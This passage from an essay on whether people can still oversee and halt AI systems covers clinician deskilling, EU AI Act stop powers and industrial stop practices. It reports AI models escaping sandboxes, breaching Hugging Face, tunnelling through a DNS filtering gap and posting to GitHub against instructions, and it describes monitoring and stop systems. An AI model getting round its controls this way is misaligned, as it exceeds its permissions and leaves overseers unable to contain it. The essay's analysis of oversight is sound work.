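The patients may have changed, though. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations nearly doubled, so doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before, but this adjustment could not account for unrecorded differences.

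On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become worse and the AI made up for only part of the loss. But the rate would also have fallen if the new patients had fewer adenomas.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections. One is that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall by a statistically significant amount. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average still fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the main measure. The fall was not significant because the number varies so much between patients. A better objection is that the doctors found just as many advanced adenomas as before. But those are usually larger, and doctors who had lost a modest amount of skill would probably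 miss small ones first.

Even if the decline was real, disuse does not explain it well. The doctors still performed 648 examinations without AI in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, and three months at that rate seem unlikely to erase a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI had made doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov describe doctors who look for the AI's markings instead of looking for polyps. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was helping. A doctor with this habit would miss more polyps when working without AI, even if she could still recognise every polyp she looked at.

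Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the change more optimistically in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. They call it "skill reallocation". A doctor whose AI reliably spots polyps may put her effort into exposing the whole bowel or deciding which polyps matter. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills she needs when the AI is absent or wrong. The study did not measure whether doctors had improved at anything else, so it can't show that they reallocated their effort. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating and said researchers still had to find out whether the effect was real.

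### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no such effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

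| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp after using AI. This rules out a lasting fall as large as the 31% in Poland, but not a smaller one. The comparison is inexact because the two studies counted slightly different things. The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret, because they gained well over a year of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

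Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because it appeared while the doctors were still using AI on other days. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable help from the AI, so they had little reason to rely on it.

A longer Japanese study counts against the idea that switching between working with and without AI is itself harmful. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital where half of the examination rooms had AI, and doctors worked both with and without it for three years. Their detection rate without AI did not decline, and those who were good at finding adenomas from the start got better. But three years of experience could have hidden a loss of skill here too. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the findings but noted that the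 study covered only one centre and that the researchers included developers of the AI.

Researchers have looked for skill loss elsewhere in medicine and found little direct evidence either way. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured it directly, the Polish one. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* says there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans. It warns that trainees who learn only with AI may never acquire the skill to recognise its errors.

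### Skills that never form

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn a programming library that was new to them, so the experiment measured learning rather than the loss of an existing skill. Developers who could use AI didn't finish the task significantly faster than the others, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without it.

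This matters for oversight because somebody has to check the code that AI writes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites a warning from Anthropic that junior engineers who learn with AI may not develop the skills to check its code. The review also reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 20% since late 2022. Whatever the cause, companies that train fewer juniors now will later have fewer seniors who can check an AI's work, even if no individual loses a skill.

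But AI doesn't always impede learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students who studied with AI did better on a later test taken without it. One study session without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and AI added roughly another quarter of that. Most of the benefit remained a week later. Students with AI were also more likely to break the rules of the first test, so cheating may account for some of their advantage.

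The two experiments disagree, perhaps because people asked the AI to do different things. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the students who gained most had asked the AI to explain things, while those who had it write text lost their gains once it was gone. Similarly, the developers who delegated their work learned less than those who stayed engaged. But the students and developers chose how to use the AI, and people who ask for explanations may be better learners anyway. Trainee doctors may benefit too. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved later colonoscopies, though they studied only six doctors.

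Some poor results after AI use reflect effort more than skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave reading-comprehension problems to 168 people who had each solved one in a preliminary test. Some had AI for the first problems but not for the last three. They solved 76% of those three, compared with 89% for people who worked without AI throughout, and they skipped more. Since they had just shown they could solve such problems, they had probably become less willing to try.

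Little is yet known about whether experienced professionals outside medicine lose skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that causal evidence in software engineering is "pending". *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that law professors at Illinois found more critical errors among students who used chatbots. But errors that students make while using a chatbot don't show how well they would have done without it.

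### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them. In their account, a user has to pursue her own task while supervising more plans and actions than she can read, so she takes shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. They then extend Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to agents, whose users have fewer chances to gather evidence and doubt conclusions.

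They add that the agent could get worse too. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents will learn to sound confident. Their mistakes would then be harder to notice, and users would approve even more of them.

Some of these steps rest on measurement and others on analogy or reasoning.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Frequent requests make people approve without attention | Users' accounts, and tests such as Anthropic's planted commands |
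| People accept suggestions that are wrong | Experiments such as the heart-sound trial |
| Extended use weakens critical thinking | Studies of other AI tools, self-reports and early findings on brain activity during essay writing |
| People who rarely intervene lose the ability to | Mainly an analogy with Bainbridge's automated plants |
| Careless approvals make agents harder to oversee | Reasoning about how developers train agents; Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" |

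The first two steps are the best supported, but they describe people who fail to use a skill. The claim that overseers lose the skill itself depends on the third and fourth steps. Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that tested people's unaided judgement both before and after they began supervising agents.

Their conclusion also treats using AI and overseeing it as much the same activity. Someone who lets an agent do her work and approves the result gets little practice. But the biologists who discovered that an agent had used one fly to represent a whole group were exercising their judgement, and checking work like this every day might well sharpen it. Whether oversight erodes an overseer's skill may depend on whether she works through the problem herself. Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other remedies, that users record their own view before they see the agent's. In the heart-sound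 trial, recording a view first did not protect physicians from bad advice, though Schlicker and colleagues think it might still help preserve their skills.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. The first point explains why supervising agents is harder, but not why people would get worse at it. The Norwegian and Japanese results give the objection some support, since doctors there kept their skills. But spotting polyps is a much narrower task than supervising an agent, and the doctors kept examining patients themselves.

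### What a long study would have to measure

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes an analysis of almost 27,000 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, in which those who adopted AI got higher marks for homework but lower marks in closed-book exams. A study of overseers' skill would similarly have to test them without the AI.

Trattner proposes a study of how using AI to check facts affects people's fact-checking skill. Researchers would test the AI users on new cases some time after they last used the system, and compare them with two other groups, one that spent the same time practising without AI and one that did something unrelated. If the AI users did worse than those who practised, that wouldn't prove they had lost skill, since both groups may have improved. To show a loss, researchers would also need to know how well each person did at the start.

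For overseers, the study would need a second test with a faulty AI present, to see whether they override it and whether they realise it should be stopped. Those who did badly without AI could take another test straight away, with a bonus for each mistake they caught. If their results recovered at once, they still had the skill but weren't using it, whereas if they recovered only after practice, they had probably lost it. Researchers should analyse newcomers separately and compare them with people who reached the same stage of training without AI.

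Ordinary work records can't show whether an individual has got worse. Researchers would need about 820 of one doctor's examinations from before the change and 820 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in her detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors in the Polish study averaged 42 before and 34 after. Testing doctors on recorded examinations with known polyps would be more efficient, because every doctor would see the same cases each time and a change in patients could not distort the result.

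Keeping some doctors off AI for years might also harm their patients. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that detection rates rose by four percentage points at US veterans' hospitals that adopted AI, in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Researchers could instead let every doctor use AI with patients and randomly assign half of them to practise regularly on recordings without it. If the doctors who did not practise gradually fell behind the others on tests without AI, lack of practice would be the likely cause.

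## Who can halt an AI system, and has anyone done so?

A reviewer who can still judge an AI system's output may reject individual mistakes, but the system keeps running. Stopping the system is usually more disruptive, and the decision may belong to somebody else. European law will soon require organisations to give the power to stop certain AI systems to the people who oversee them. The fullest public record of anyone using such a power comes from the AI company OpenAI, which halted parts of its own work several times in 2026.

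### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that overseers can override them and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions and guard against trusting it too much. If a system identifies people at a distance, such as by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

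Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Because the Act lists authority separately from training, a deployer can't comply just by training an employee whom nobody would obey.

Neither article requires anyone to rehearse a stop. Suppliers must test high-risk systems before selling them, and may test the stop function too, but an overseer could then work for ten years without using it. Article 26 does require a deployer to suspend a system if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. As with American mine inspectors' orders, this duty begins only when somebody recognises the danger, which might never happen in an organisation whose overseers had stopped looking for it.

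These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. Until then, there will be no enforcement cases to show how much authority an overseer must have in practice.

### Governments' power over AI models

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had a separate power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as chatbots. It can require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine one that refuses.

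By early December, the Commission had not announced any such restriction, but four months is too short to learn much from that. If a restriction were justified once a year on average, and a Commission ready to act imposed it 90% of the time, there would still be a 74% chance of it imposing none in four months.

The Act also lets the Commission negotiate first and accept binding commitments from the developer instead. The nuclear regulators made a similar bargain over Davis-Besse. Commitments may make a model safer sooner than a legal fight would, but if the Commission always accepts them, it will have no precedent for restricting a model when it needs to.

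The Commission's power may not cover the most dangerous stage of development either, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the EU's rules, mainly covers models it has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around the people and systems overseeing it.

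In the United States, two members of Congress introduced a bill in July 2026 that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. A Senate bill would leave control of the kill switch with the companies, but one senator blocked it. Stan reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) that California's governor paid more attention to whether such a switch would work, signing an order in September that told state officials to promote one for the most capable models and check it regularly.

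### What deployers can stop

Many deployers use a model that runs on its developer's computers, so deployer and developer share the ability to stop it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for business customers, describes three arrangements, depending on how the customer's software connects to the model. In some cases, OpenAI can block a conversation when its monitoring detects misbehavior by the model. In others, it can only send an alert to the customer's software. The monitoring does not run for customers who use the Chat Completions interface.

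A customer who gets an alert at three in the morning therefore needs its own way to stop the agent and someone ready to use it. There is little public evidence on how many deployers have such a procedure or have ever tried it. Stopping a model everywhere is even harder. Stan cites experts who point out that large models run in many data centres, that engineers design these centres to keep working when one part fails, and that a company may not control all of them.

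Developers have sometimes withdrawn systems that people were already using. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. The withdrawal caused little disruption because users went back to the previous version. The water-utility crews who could hand a job to someone else also had a way to keep the work going.

OpenAI also suspended a model that its staff were using. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes the company's account of one incident. Staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging app, but the project's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a gap in its sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it off the internet, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models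 had given up on that part of the task.

OpenAI restored access after adding safeguards, which it tested by replaying some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. This resembles a seeded test of the monitoring software, but it didn't test whether a person who received the alert would have stopped the model.

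### Four halts in three months

In July 2026, several OpenAI models got around their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next three months, OpenAI stopped or held back its own work at least four times.

| When | What prompted it | What OpenAI stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | The Hugging Face breach | Research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet | OpenAI restarted each kind of work separately, under tighter controls |
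| Announced 18 August | The breach, and signs that a model called Astra might be dangerous | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Its largest planned training run stayed on hold |
| Announced 25 September | An agent that reached the internet from a sandbox on 20 September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | OpenAI had resumed training by 23 October, without internet access |
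| Announced 28 September | Researchers' concerns about a new model | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI held the model back |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the August pause. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at this level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a person gives it only a broad goal.

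Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's written policy required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Chevron adopted a similar rule after the Richmond fire, specifying in advance which leaks require a shutdown. OpenAI slowed down because it could not show that Astra was below the threshold. American nuclear regulators seemed to want stronger evidence in 2001, when they hesitated to close a reactor without proof that it was leaking.

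The company's executives have the power to make these decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. OpenAI's account of the August pause does not name the person who ordered it.

OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that staff without formal authority can still influence a release decision. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company acted because of concerns its researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

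If OpenAI waited because of the researchers' concerns, the researchers had real authority in this case, unlike the workers who recommended a shutdown at Richmond. But that explanation comes from OpenAI, which had other reasons to wait. It had just disclosed several incidents involving its agents, so a release that went wrong would have been especially embarrassing.

### The stop that took two and a half hours

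The incident that led to the September pause tested whether staff could stop a model that was already misbehaving. On 20 September, an agent in training was trying to answer a research question without internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, and used that gap to send questions to an outside chatbot.

According to Stan, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to abandon this model's training and start a new run.

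A month earlier, OpenAI had published a rule for cases where its monitoring finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If the September alert was in this category, the teams missed that deadline by about two hours.

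The delay may have occurred because staff assumed the automatic stop had worked, which would resemble the complacency Parasuraman and colleagues found in their experiments. Staff may instead have spent the time investigating, or lacked a quick way to end the run. Long disuse is an unlikely explanation, because the company had paused training only weeks before. However, its leaders' practice in postponing work over several days would not necessarily help an employee stop a running model within minutes.

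OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central system for urgent stops, which tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a model in training has to keep requesting permission to produce more output. When a monitor or a person orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as ended, and the computers running the model reject its next request. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because those computers store permissions for a short time. OpenAI wants to eliminate this delay.

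The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring program has decided to stop the job. If the September incident happened again, the alert again took 12 minutes, and staff used their full 30 minutes to examine it, the agent would run for about 43 minutes, compared with 162 in September. Nearly all of the 43 minutes would be spent detecting the problem and deciding what to do.

If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, every request for permission fails and the models stop. A fault would therefore interrupt OpenAI's research, whereas a neglected stop button can fail without anyone noticing. This gives OpenAI a strong reason to repair the system, but also a reason to create exceptions if it fails often. Control Room covers all research on OpenAI's most capable models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements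 for taking a model offline.

The monitoring software can pause a job without human approval. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) says that training now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. If the software makes most stops, OpenAI's staff will get less practice at stopping jobs, but they will still need to step in when an automatic stop fails, as one did in September.

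### Did using the power strengthen it?

OpenAI's second pause in training covered more than its first and may have come more easily. In August, the company paused one kind of training on models it intended to release. In September, it also stopped testing its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again as new problems appeared. People inside the company can now cite both pauses as precedents, which should make the next one easier to justify.

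The company also put some of the burden of proof on those who want to continue a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing it, so that training doesn't continue by default. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind that the aviation and nuclear industries use. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, and a documentation requirement can become a formality if nobody rejects weak documents.

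These changes don't show that using the power strengthened it. The dangers were also growing, and Congress and the public were pressuring the company. In the threshold calculation for a plant operator, either a higher chance of disaster or less blame for stopping would produce more stops. To tell these two causes apart, one would need to know whether OpenAI now stops for warnings it would have let pass in June.

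The pauses may also have been easier for OpenAI than they look. The blog thezvi gives OpenAI credit but argues that a company has to start by doing the right thing when it is easy, or even when failing to do it would be harder. It adds that OpenAI has not made an extended commitment to pausing its most advanced work. OpenAI did report "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Still, it resumed training within four weeks of announcing the September pause. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI tightened its security controls first, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. A pause of many months, while a competitor moved ahead,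 would be a much harder test.

### Are AI companies getting used to warnings?

Barkett and colleagues would not expect such pauses to be enough. They extend Vaughan's theory to AI companies and identify four conditions that they think preceded earlier disasters. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle. Companies treat each release without a catastrophe as evidence that the next will be safe. Safety researchers may know things that never reach the people who decide. Outside oversight is weak, because the companies write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety rules.

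They compare this last condition with the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf. Managers at the regulator overruled their own engineers, and two of the aircraft later crashed. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies have even more of the relevant knowledge, because people learn how to evaluate the most advanced systems mainly by building them.

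OpenAI's record offers evidence both for and against them. The company paused training over a sandbox escape that was less severe than the Hugging Face breach, which it probably would not have done if it had come to regard escapes as normal. But thezvi commented on the GitHub incident that OpenAI seemed to have accepted that its models would try to get around their sandboxes, and a company can get used to the attempts even if it responds to every escape that succeeds.

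According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, argued in August that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, and supported this with a 186-page risk report. Anthropic may have been right, and it did at least give its reasons. In September, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused non-essential training after its own models escaped from test environments, but gave no source.

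Some companies have also weakened their written commitments to stop. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training whenever its safeguards fell short and adopted a weaker one that depends partly on how far it leads its competitors. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

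Both of these changes count in favour of the theory under the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed for policy revisions, because both explicitly mention competitors. OpenAI's stricter rules after the Hugging Face breach count against the theory, because they followed new information about safety. A few revisions can't settle whether the theory is right, and a company might reasonably think that pausing alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead.

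Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their comparison. An engineer can inspect a damaged O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning. AI companies also discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did, and employ many people who study them. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't help if the managers who want to release a model can overrule the people who object.

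They therefore recommend giving safety staff authority to delay or halt a release without those managers being able to override them. Managers would have to answer objections in writing, and a model would move to wider use only after positive evidence that it is safe. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group falls short of this standard because OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

If only the teams that build AI models have the relevant knowledge, though, an independent safety officer could end up approving whatever they tell her is safe. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that someone with the right to decide will still defer to people who know much more than she does. The officer would need her own access to the AI models and enough staff to test them.

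### Would a protected veto be used?

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose a related power over military uses of AI research, an institutional veto. They argue that universities and companies produce many ethics statements but rarely give anyone the power to refuse. The veto would be a formal authority to halt the transfer or use of research when there is a credible risk of harm, such as weapons development or surveillance of marginalised groups. Researchers could still study and publish what they liked.

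The veto would belong to a committee on which people from the communities at risk have the same voting power as technical experts. Triggers set in advance would limit when the committee could act. Others could appeal its decisions, and its members would have protection against retaliation. Universities could create such committees by changing their contracts, without waiting for a treaty. These features address several reasons workers hesitate to use stop-work authority, including fear of reprisal and doubt about who should decide.

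Sahoo and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a simple model. Responsibility is split among *n* people or organisations, and each one after the first cooperates with a probability of 0.95. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then

0.95^(*n* − 1) ÷ *n*,

which is 13% when *n* is 6. Competition also weakens restraint, because anyone who holds back loses money to those who don't. With the paper's default numbers, each party ends up exercising only 15% of full restraint. Even a perfect ethics review then prevents just 13% × 15%, or about 2%, of the harm.

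The model represents a veto by setting the enforceable share to 100% and restraint to the level the veto requires. If that level is 80%, the veto prevents 80% of the harm. But this assumes that the committee always uses the veto when it should. If it did so in only one case in ten, the veto would prevent 8% of the harm. The model therefore shows the most a veto could achieve, and leaves out the possibility that the committee's authority is nominal.

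The historical precedents don't fill this gap. Sahoo and colleagues treat the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example of veto power, but its inspectors can only check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons and report what they find. The agency depends on governments to act. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile group could capture a veto committee and that institutions may resist creating one. They also call for researchers to document real veto decisions so that later committees have precedents to follow.

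## What keeps a rarely used power working?

A record of past vetoes may make the next one easier for a committee to issue, but it won't help members who no longer recognise a danger. Different losses require different remedies, so an organisation needs to know what its overseers lack before it spends money on a remedy.

| Remedy | What it should preserve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, cheap calls for help | Willingness, standing and the habit of noticing | Staff who are free to respond |
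| Stop criteria fixed in advance | Standing, since nobody has to win an argument | Needless stops |
| Rehearsal | Skill, and equipment that works | Training time and simulators |
| Seeded tests | Attention | Reviewers' time and trust |
| Automated checks of routine actions | Attention for weightier decisions | Less contact with ordinary work |
| Independent reporting and protection from second-guessing | Willingness and standing | Some poor decisions to stop go uncriticised |
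| Paid time for manual work | Skill | Lost output |

### A cord that people pull all day

Any worker on a Toyota assembly line can signal a problem by pulling a cord or pressing a button, a system called andon. Pulling the cord usually doesn't stop the line, although people often say it does. According to Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), the cord lights a lamp on a signboard, and a supervisor hurries to the station. Meanwhile, the line keeps moving towards a fixed position, where each station has finished one complete job.

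The supervisor has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds, according to another post on Lean Blog (2026), which cites Liker and Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*. If the two of them fix the problem in time, the supervisor pulls the cord again and the line keeps moving. Otherwise the line stops at the fixed position.

After the first pull, the line stops unless somebody acts to keep it running. The worker only has to decide whether the problem justifies a call for help, not whether it justifies a stop. In the earlier plant example, a disaster cost 1,000 and a shutdown cost 10, so even without blame a shutdown made sense only when the chance of disaster exceeded 1%. If a call for help costs 0.5 and removes the danger, it makes sense at any chance above 0.05%. All twenty of the plant's yearly warning signs would then justify a call, whereas only ten justified a shutdown, so the operator would get twice as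 much practice and her colleagues would get used to hearing from her.

Toyota's workers use the cord constantly, although the counts disagree. Schifferes (2007) reported in the BBC article *The triumph of lean production* that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled it 2,000 times a week. The training company Gemba Academy, citing the plant's virtual tour, puts the figure at 5,000 times a day, more than twelve times as many. The figures may come from different years or count different things. Schifferes also reported that workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled the cord twice a week. Even the lower Toyota figure is a thousand times Ford's, a gap far too large for plant size to explain.

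Because the Dearborn plant was new, its workers can't have lost the habit through years of disuse. Schifferes blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Lean Blog's *Did Ford’s Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026) adds that Ford had consulted former Toyota staff and created a team leader role to answer the calls. Ford's finance staff then found that a sister plant without team leaders had comparable output and quality, and the role disappeared. By its own account, the post relies on limited sources, and it isn't clear whether Ford cut the role before or after the BBC's count.

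The main expense is the staff who answer the calls. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) describes a visit to another Toyota plant, where the visitor counted about one team leader for every eight workers and saw workers pulling cords almost constantly, but saw the line stop only once. Companies can quietly lose this capacity, and a worker who pulls the cord and gets no answer has a good reason not to pull it again. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) quotes an anonymous 2019 review in which a worker at Hino, a truck maker then owned by Toyota, said that team leaders were usually filling in at a station and "not really available".

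These comparisons are between companies, so they can't prove that frequent calls keep people willing to stop the line. Workers at the Richmond refinery regularly stopped small jobs but weren't ready to shut down a unit. Using andon for small problems may prepare workers better for large ones, because they do the same thing in both cases. But a refinery, unlike a car line, can't restart within minutes.

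An AI agent is closer to a car assembly line in that it can often pause between actions with little disruption. A reviewer could have a button that calls a colleague and makes the agent pause before its next irreversible action unless one of them approves that action. The employer would still have to pay for a colleague with time to answer.

### Deciding when to stop before anything goes wrong

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded from the Richmond fire that companies should not rely on stop-work authority as a safeguard, and ranked it below formal procedures. It preferred criteria a company sets in advance, because people in an emergency then only have to decide whether the situation meets them.

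Under Chevron's new protocol for leaks, staff clear the area of anyone they don't need, and a group of operators, managers, inspectors and engineers meets at a safe distance. They go through a checklist covering the likely cause, the temperature and pressure, the pipe's history, and whether the fluid is toxic or hot enough to ignite by itself. The protocol also describes situations in which they must shut down. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a leak like the one in 2012 would now require a shutdown.

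Under such a rule, a worker who wants a shutdown needs to show only that the oil is hot enough to ignite and that nobody can isolate the pipe, not that the pipe will burst. If the leak turns out to be minor, her managers can blame the rule instead of her. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board wanted the whole industry to adopt this approach. It criticised a standard for saying that companies "may want to create" a leak procedure, and for not recommending a shutdown when staff could not prove it was safe to continue.

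Shutting down whenever a leak meets the criteria will cause some needless shutdowns. Suppose one in 50 of these leaks would end in disaster. With the same costs as before, 50 shutdowns cost 500 and prevent a loss of 1,000. If only one in 200 would end in disaster, the company pays 2,000 to prevent the same loss, and its managers will soon want to relax the criteria.

Fixed criteria also depend on correct information. Some firefighters at Richmond thought the oil was about 130°F, when it was nearly 640°F. The safety plan drawn up at the scene recorded the oil's pressure but not its temperature, and nobody there knew how thin the pipe had become. The new checklist includes a question about temperature, but somebody still has to answer it correctly.

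A company also can't write criteria for a danger it hasn't thought of. Before the fire, Chevron's refinery had instructions for fires, oil spills and releases of hydrogen sulfide, but none for assessing a leak of hazardous fluid, and the company had not noticed the gap. People therefore still need the authority to stop for a reason the criteria don't cover. Telling them to follow only the criteria would weaken that authority.

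The strongest evidence against relying on written criteria alone comes from airlines. Their rules specify when pilots must abandon an unstable approach, but crews rarely do, and nobody in the cockpit can enforce the rule against both pilots. OpenAI, however, slowed Astra's development in August 2026 when its written policy required it to. The difference may be that OpenAI's leaders had days to decide and the public was watching, while pilots have seconds and usually land safely anyway.

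Software can enforce some criteria for stopping a system even if no one has the courage to act. But automatic stops can fail, as one did at OpenAI in September, so people still need to practise stopping the system themselves.

### Rehearsing the stop

American reactor operators must regularly show that they can handle emergencies they may never meet. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing rules, they repeat a training programme at least every two years. They must pass a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. Power plants normally hold the operating test on a simulator.

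The rules also restrict operators who fall out of practice. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. One who falls short must spend 40 hours doing the job under another operator's direction before she can return to the controls alone.

Simulators suit the kind of skill that fades fastest, the judgement needed to interpret a rare situation. The training requirement's effect is hard to measure because it applies to every licensed operator, which leaves no untrained group for comparison. It also can't preserve everything, and the operators who slept at Peach Bottom had licences. An exercise in which everyone expects a shutdown gives an operator no practice at ordering one while a manager argues for another hour of production. Trainers could easily add this by having someone play the manager.

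Financial firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union also have to test their equipment. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which took effect in 2018, requires them to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. As part of a yearly self-assessment, they must test whether this and their other controls can withstand heavy order flows or market stress. The EU's AI Act doesn't require overseers to rehearse a stop.

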